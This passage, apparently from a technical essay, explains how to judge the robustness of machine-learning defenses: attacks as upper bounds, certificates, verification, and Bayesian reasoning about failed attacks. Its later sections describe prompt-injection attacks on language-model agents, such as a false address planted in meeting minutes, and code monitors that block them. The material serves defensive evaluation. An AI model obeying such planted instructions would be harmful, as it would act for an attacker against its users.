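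In a fair test, the designer would therefore submit a finished defense and somebody else would then run the agent against it. If the agent breaks the defense, the designer can patch it and submit it again, but each new submission also reveals more about what the agent can't do. A leaderboard that used agents would have to limit the number of submissions, or at least publish that number beside the score.

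## What a failed attack proves about robustness

True robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which no allowed change makes the model answer wrongly. For a test set of $n$ images, it is

$$R = \frac{\text{number of images } x_i \text{ with } f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in B(x_i)}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$, and $B(x_i)$ is the set of images the attacker can turn $x_i$ into under the threat model, including $x_i$ itself.

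An attack tries only some of the images in $B(x_i)$. If one of them fools the model, $x_i$ doesn't count toward $R$. If none does, $x_i$ may be robust, or the attack may have missed an image that fools the model. The $x_i$ on which the attack fails therefore include all the robust ones and possibly others, so the model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on $R$. This is true of any attack, whether a person or a program designed it, as long as the images it tries stay in $B(x_i)$.

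Suppose an evaluator tests a defense on 1,000 images. The first attack leaves 450 of them correctly classified, and a second attack breaks 30 of those, leaving 420. The second attack may be much weaker than the first overall, but it still lowers the count because the evaluator keeps only the images that survive both. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the model's answer, then covers 300 of these 420 images. The other 120 may or may not be robust, so robust accuracy on this set is between 30% and 42%.

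A stronger attack can lower the 42%, and a better proof method can raise the 30%. A third attack that fails changes neither figure. So a failed attack proves nothing about robustness, but it can be evidence of robustness, only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a weak defense.

### Sampling error and random defenses

The interval from 30% to 42% describes these 1,000 images. For the wider population they came from, each end has a sampling error of about

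$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

at the usual 95% confidence level, where $p$ is the measured share. This is 2.8 points at the lower end and 3.1 points at the upper end, so the interval widens to roughly 27% to 45%. With only 100 images, the error at the upper end would be almost 10 points. Testing more images reduces this error, but it does nothing about the 12-point gap between the attacks and the proof. A paper can report robust accuracy to two decimal places on 10,000 images and still be wrong by 50 points because the attack was poor.

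Randomized defenses complicate the definition because they can classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Suppose a defense classifies an unaltered image correctly 95% of the time. If an evaluator runs it 100 times and counts any wrong answer as a break, the image will almost certainly count as broken without any attack. A more sensible measure takes the lowest probability of a correct answer that an attacker can cause for each image and averages it over all images. To estimate this, the evaluator fixes the altered image and then tests it on fresh random draws. Otherwise, a lucky draw during the attack can count as a success, and the result is no longer an upper bound on robustness.

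An average success rate can also understate the danger from an attacker who can retry. If an altered image fools the defense only 10% of the time, an attacker who can submit it 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. Before measuring anything, the evaluator has to decide whether the threat model allows retries.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing makes a new classifier out of an existing one. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Since the old and new clouds overlap heavily, the vote can't shift much, and a theorem gives the size of change that is certain to leave the winner in place:

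$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning class, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the evaluator takes $p_B = 1 - p_A$, the formula becomes $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For example, if colour values range from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32.

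This radius limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change of 8/255 to each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers has a length of 1.74, over five times the certified radius of 0.32. If every number changes by the same amount, that radius guarantees protection only up to about 1.5/255. A defense with a smoothing certificate can therefore still be highly vulnerable under the threat model that most of the attacks on image defenses use. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) describes the same difficulty in turning guarantees about Euclidean length into protection against per-pixel attacks.

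Nobody knows the vote shares exactly either, so the evaluator estimates them from samples. If 200 noisy copies all get the same answer, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.966, which allows a radius of at most 0.46. Certifying a radius of 0.95 for a single image at the same noise level takes about 100,000 copies that all get the same answer. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports accuracy under attack up to 30 points above certified accuracy and attributes the gap to using only 200 samples. But its attacks were transferred from a different model, so a stronger attack might have narrowed the gap by lowering the accuracy under attack.

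### Exact verification

Other certificates come from analyzing the network itself. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, an exact verifier computes the smallest lead that the correct class can have over any other class:

$$m = \min_{x' \in B(x)}\; \min_{i \neq y}\; \big(f(x')_y - f(x')_i\big)$$

where $f(x')_i$ is the raw score of class $i$. If $m$ is positive, no allowed change can fool the network. If $m$ is negative, the image at which the verifier found the minimum is an adversarial example. An exact verifier that finishes therefore settles the matter, which no attack can do when it fails.

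Finishing is the hard part. The problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Practical verifiers use a method called branch and bound:

1. Compute a cheap lower bound on $m$. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer.
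2. If the lower bound is positive, stop. The image is certified.
3. Otherwise, pick a unit that the attacker could switch either on or off, and treat the two cases separately. Fixing the unit's state makes it a simple linear function, which tightens the bounds.
4. Repeat until every case has a positive bound, an adversarial example turns up, or time runs out.

The bounds that are quick to compute are often very loose. For example, if two units output the same value $x$ between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval propagation treats the units as independent and gives a difference between −1 and 1. Such errors grow from layer to layer. Splitting into cases removes them but is slow, because 50 undecided units may produce up to 2^50 cases, or about 10^15.

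Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the search by building networks whose output can't change quickly. If a two-class network's score is $f(x)$, and moving the input by a distance of 1 never changes the score by more than $K$, then no change shorter than $|f(x)|/K$ can flip the answer. Computing this takes almost no time. A good value for $K$ is hard to get because the usual estimate multiplies the layers' separate limits. Ten layers with a limit of 1.5 each give 58, even if the whole network never changes nearly that fast. Hu and colleagues keep every layer's limit at 1 and have scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters. These certificates don't depend on random sampling, but they again concern Euclidean length.

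### The present gap

Recent results on CIFAR-10, where each pixel can change by up to 8/255, show how far apart the two bounds can be. The figures in the table come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

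| Model | Source | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust model on RobustBench | Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.28% | – |
| Adversarially trained network | Melis and colleagues | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Same design, trained for certification | Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Adversarially trained network | De Palma | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
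| Same design, trained for certification | De Palma | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| SortNet, a specialized design | Melis and colleagues | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

The highest accuracy under attack is about 35 points above the highest certified accuracy, but the two figures come from different networks, so any one network doesn't necessarily have a 35-point gap. For networks trained for certification, the gap is tiny. The network that Melis and colleagues trained has a true robust accuracy between 35.84% and 36.69% on the test images. The true robust accuracy of most published defenses isn't known this precisely.

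At the other extreme, the adversarially trained networks have a certified accuracy of zero because the verifier ran out of time, which is not evidence that they are weak. Melis and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image and could not verify any of the first ten. De Palma tried the first 500 images with up to 600 seconds each. Under AutoAttack, these networks appear about five points more robust than the certified ones, but researchers have proved only that the certified ones are at least 35% robust.

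Attacks and certificates can also rank two defenses differently. In a controlled comparison at the smaller limit of 2/255, Melis and colleagues' method had 68.38% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.20% certified accuracy. De Palma's method scored higher under AutoAttack, at 69.97%, but lower on certified accuracy, at 59.80%. Each method's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, and these ranges overlap, so the true order is unknown.

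### What a certificate costs and leaves out

Networks are easy to verify only if they are trained to be. Melis and colleagues combine two training goals, one that rewards correct answers on adversarial examples and one that rewards tight interval bounds. The second goal favors networks whose behavior is simple enough to bound with little computation, but this simplicity lowers accuracy. Their certified network's accuracy on unaltered images is about 20 percentage points lower than that of the adversarially trained network it learned from.

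Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 98 RobustBench models with ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. The robust models averaged 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images, about 12 points below the best ordinary network. The average gap was 7.6 points when they were compared with ordinary networks of the same design, although Bunzel had to substitute a similar design in more than half of these comparisons. The most robust model was only about six points below the best ordinary network. A certified model that misclassifies nearly half of all unaltered images is hard to recommend for most uses, even if its proofs are sound.

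A certificate also covers only the stated threat model. A proof that no per-pixel change of up to 8/255 can fool the network doesn't cover rotating the picture, putting a sticker on the object, or changing a few pixels completely. Each proof applies to a single image. For a new image without a known correct label, it can show only that the network's answer is stable, and that answer may still be wrong.

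Attacks remain useful even when certificates are available, because an attack that nobody expects to succeed is still an easy test of the verifier. Correctly computed certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack on the same images. If an attack breaks an image with a supposedly exact certificate, either the verifier has a bug or the attack used a perturbation that the threat model doesn't allow.

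### Guarantees from the design of a system

Certificates of this kind suit images because the attacker may make only small, precisely defined changes. But an attacker who plants instructions in a web page can usually write any text she likes, and it is far beyond current verifiers to prove that a large language model responds safely to every possible text. Designers can instead leave the model unchanged and limit what the surrounding system lets it do.

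*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system proposed in 2025 that uses one language model to write a plan and another to read untrusted documents. The planning model sees only the user's request, and the reading model can't use any tools. An interpreter made of ordinary code then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action.

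Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to Bob, and an attacker has planted a false address for Bob in the minutes. The model that reads the minutes may return the false address. The plan still contains only the step of sending one document to one person, so the attacker can't add a step that deletes files. The interpreter also tracks that the address came from an untrusted document, and a suitable policy will block sending anything there. The protection works even if the attacker completely controls the output of the model that reads the minutes.

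According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. Task performance may be worse on other kinds of work, because an assistant can't plan everything in advance if its next step depends on what it reads.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, draws the line between what designers can prove and what they can only measure more explicitly. Every input arrives through one of four channels, ranked from the operator's own instructions down through the user's request and retrieved documents to web pages. A monitor made of ordinary code applies a few rules:

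- A value computed from several inputs gets the rank of the lowest one.
- Nothing in the text of an input can raise its rank.
- The task comes from the highest-ranked instruction present.
- An action goes ahead only if the inputs controlling it have a high enough rank.

A given number of inputs has only finitely many combinations of ranks, so a program can check them all. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 configurations and found none in which an untrusted input could change the task or authorize an action. This finding extends to any number of inputs, because adding an input can never raise the rank of the result. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it would still hold against a better attack on the model, or even if somebody had deliberately trained the model to misbehave.

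The text that the model writes has no such guarantee. Shkolnikov's system has the model strip commands out of untrusted text before using it, and labels what remains with its source. This raised the share of injections that failed from 27% to 94% on a fixed set, and 87% failed when attackers adapted to the defense. In one successful attack, a request to summarize the relationship between two characters produced a haiku. No files were at risk, but an attacker who can turn a summary into a haiku might also be able to make it misleading, which could harm a user who relies on it.

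The 94% and the 87% are upper bounds, like any accuracy under attack. The adaptive tests used only 30 scenarios for each type of attacker, so the true rate behind the 87% could easily be 70% or 95%. Shkolnikov designed the defense, the attacks and the test cases, and he asks others to attack the defense.

The proof assumes that the operator, the monitor and the software that carries out actions are all uncompromised, and that every input arrives through the right channel. An attacker can try to violate these assumptions. If a user pastes a web page containing an attacker's text into her request, the system may treat that text as hers. Shkolnikov suggests a separate channel for pasted data, but somebody still has to assign the data to it correctly. Attackers facing a system like this have good reason to look for mistakes in the channels and policies, where ordinary software security applies,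 instead of attacking the model.

### The comparison with ciphers

Someone might object that this asks too much of defenses. Nobody has proved that the ciphers protecting bank transfers are unbreakable, yet people trust them because capable attackers have tried and failed to break them for decades. By this reasoning, failed attacks should also be enough to justify trust in image classifiers and chatbots.

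The reply is correct that trust doesn't always need a proof. But failed attacks on a major cipher are much better evidence than failed attacks on a typical machine-learning defense.

Many people attack ciphers, using different methods and with strong reasons to succeed, and the design stays fixed while they work. Most defenses against adversarial examples are tested only by their own designers, a standard attack and perhaps one outside group. Few have been tested by the strongest human attackers with large computing budgets. According to Nasr and colleagues, security researchers consider a system robust only when such attackers can't reliably get past it.

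Cryptographers also have a better idea of how close an attacker has come to breaking a cipher. They attack weakened versions and estimate the computing power needed to break the full one, which for a good cipher is far more than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues contrast this with defenses that an attacker could beat by running a cluster of graphics cards for 24 hours. Researchers usually have no such estimate for a machine-learning defense that has survived an attack. Max-Mahalanobis held up well under one of AutoAttack's losses and collapsed under another, and the first result gave no indication of how close the attack was to succeeding.

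Cryptography also differs in its formal theory. Its definitions of security cover every attacker with limited computing power, and many protocols come with a proof that breaking them would also solve some well-studied hard problem. Decades of failed attempts to solve that problem are therefore evidence that every protocol relying on it is secure. When a neural network survives an attack, the result is very little evidence that other networks are robust.

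Adversarial training has held up under years of varied attacks, so it is reasonable to trust its robustness figures more than those of a defense published last month, even without a robustness certificate.

### What survival is worth

A short calculation shows how much a failed attack should change an evaluator's mind. Let $b$ be the share of defenses that are breakable, meaning that some attack would reduce their accuracy far below what their designers claim. Let $h$ be the chance that the attacker breaks a defense, given that it is breakable. If a defense survives, the probability that it is breakable anyway is

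$$\frac{b(1-h)}{b(1-h) + (1-b)}$$

Suppose that 90 out of 100 new defenses are breakable and an automated attacker finds 37% of the breaks. It breaks about 33 defenses, so 57 breakable ones survive along with the 10 robust ones. The probability that a surviving defense is breakable is then 57/67, or 85%. The evaluator started at 90%, so she has learned almost nothing from the failed attack. The table repeats the calculation for stronger attackers and other starting probabilities.

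| Share of breaks the attacker finds | If 50% of defenses are breakable | If 90% are | If 99% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 39% | 85% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% | 50% |

If 90% of defenses are breakable and an attacker breaks nine out of ten of those, a defense that survives the attack has only about a 50% chance of being robust. Survival is convincing evidence only when the attacker almost never misses a break. The comparison with ciphers is useful here because decades of varied attacks make it very unlikely that a practical weakness has been missed.

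These inputs are illustrative. Outside evaluators have broken most of the defenses they examined, which makes 90% plausible, but they tend to examine defenses that look breakable. The 37% is the share of all tested defenses, not just the breakable ones, that the best ensemble of agents in AutoAdvExBench broke. The formula also assumes that the designer didn't pick this draft because the same attacker had failed against it.

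The attacker's hit rate on new defenses is the hardest number to estimate. Researchers can measure a hit rate only on defenses they know are breakable because someone has already broken them, and these are probably easier to break than defenses whose weaknesses nobody has found. The published breaks may also be in an agent's training data or a search program's library, which would help it more with old defenses than with new ones. Both effects would make the measured hit rate too high, so surviving an attack would look more reassuring than it is.

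An evaluator can measure something closer to the hit rate by planting a weakness in the defense she is testing, as in the check on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. This gives a rate per image rather than per defense, and a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, but the method doesn't rely on the attacker's record against other defenses.

Running the attacker repeatedly could raise a low hit rate. If each run had an independent 37% chance of breaking a breakable defense, five runs would break 90% of such defenses and ten would break 99%. Ten failed runs would then lower the probability that a defense is breakable from 90% to 8%, and the extra runs would cost very little.

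But runs of the same agent are not independent. Suppose that 40% of breakable defenses have a weakness that this agent can never find, for example because it doesn't recognize a misleading gradient. Then even an unlimited number of runs can break at most 60% of the breakable defenses, and a defense that survives them all still has a 78% chance of being breakable. Suppose the evaluator then tries a different attacker, human or automated, that can break 80% of the breakable defenses the agent misses. If this attacker fails too, the probability drops to 42%.
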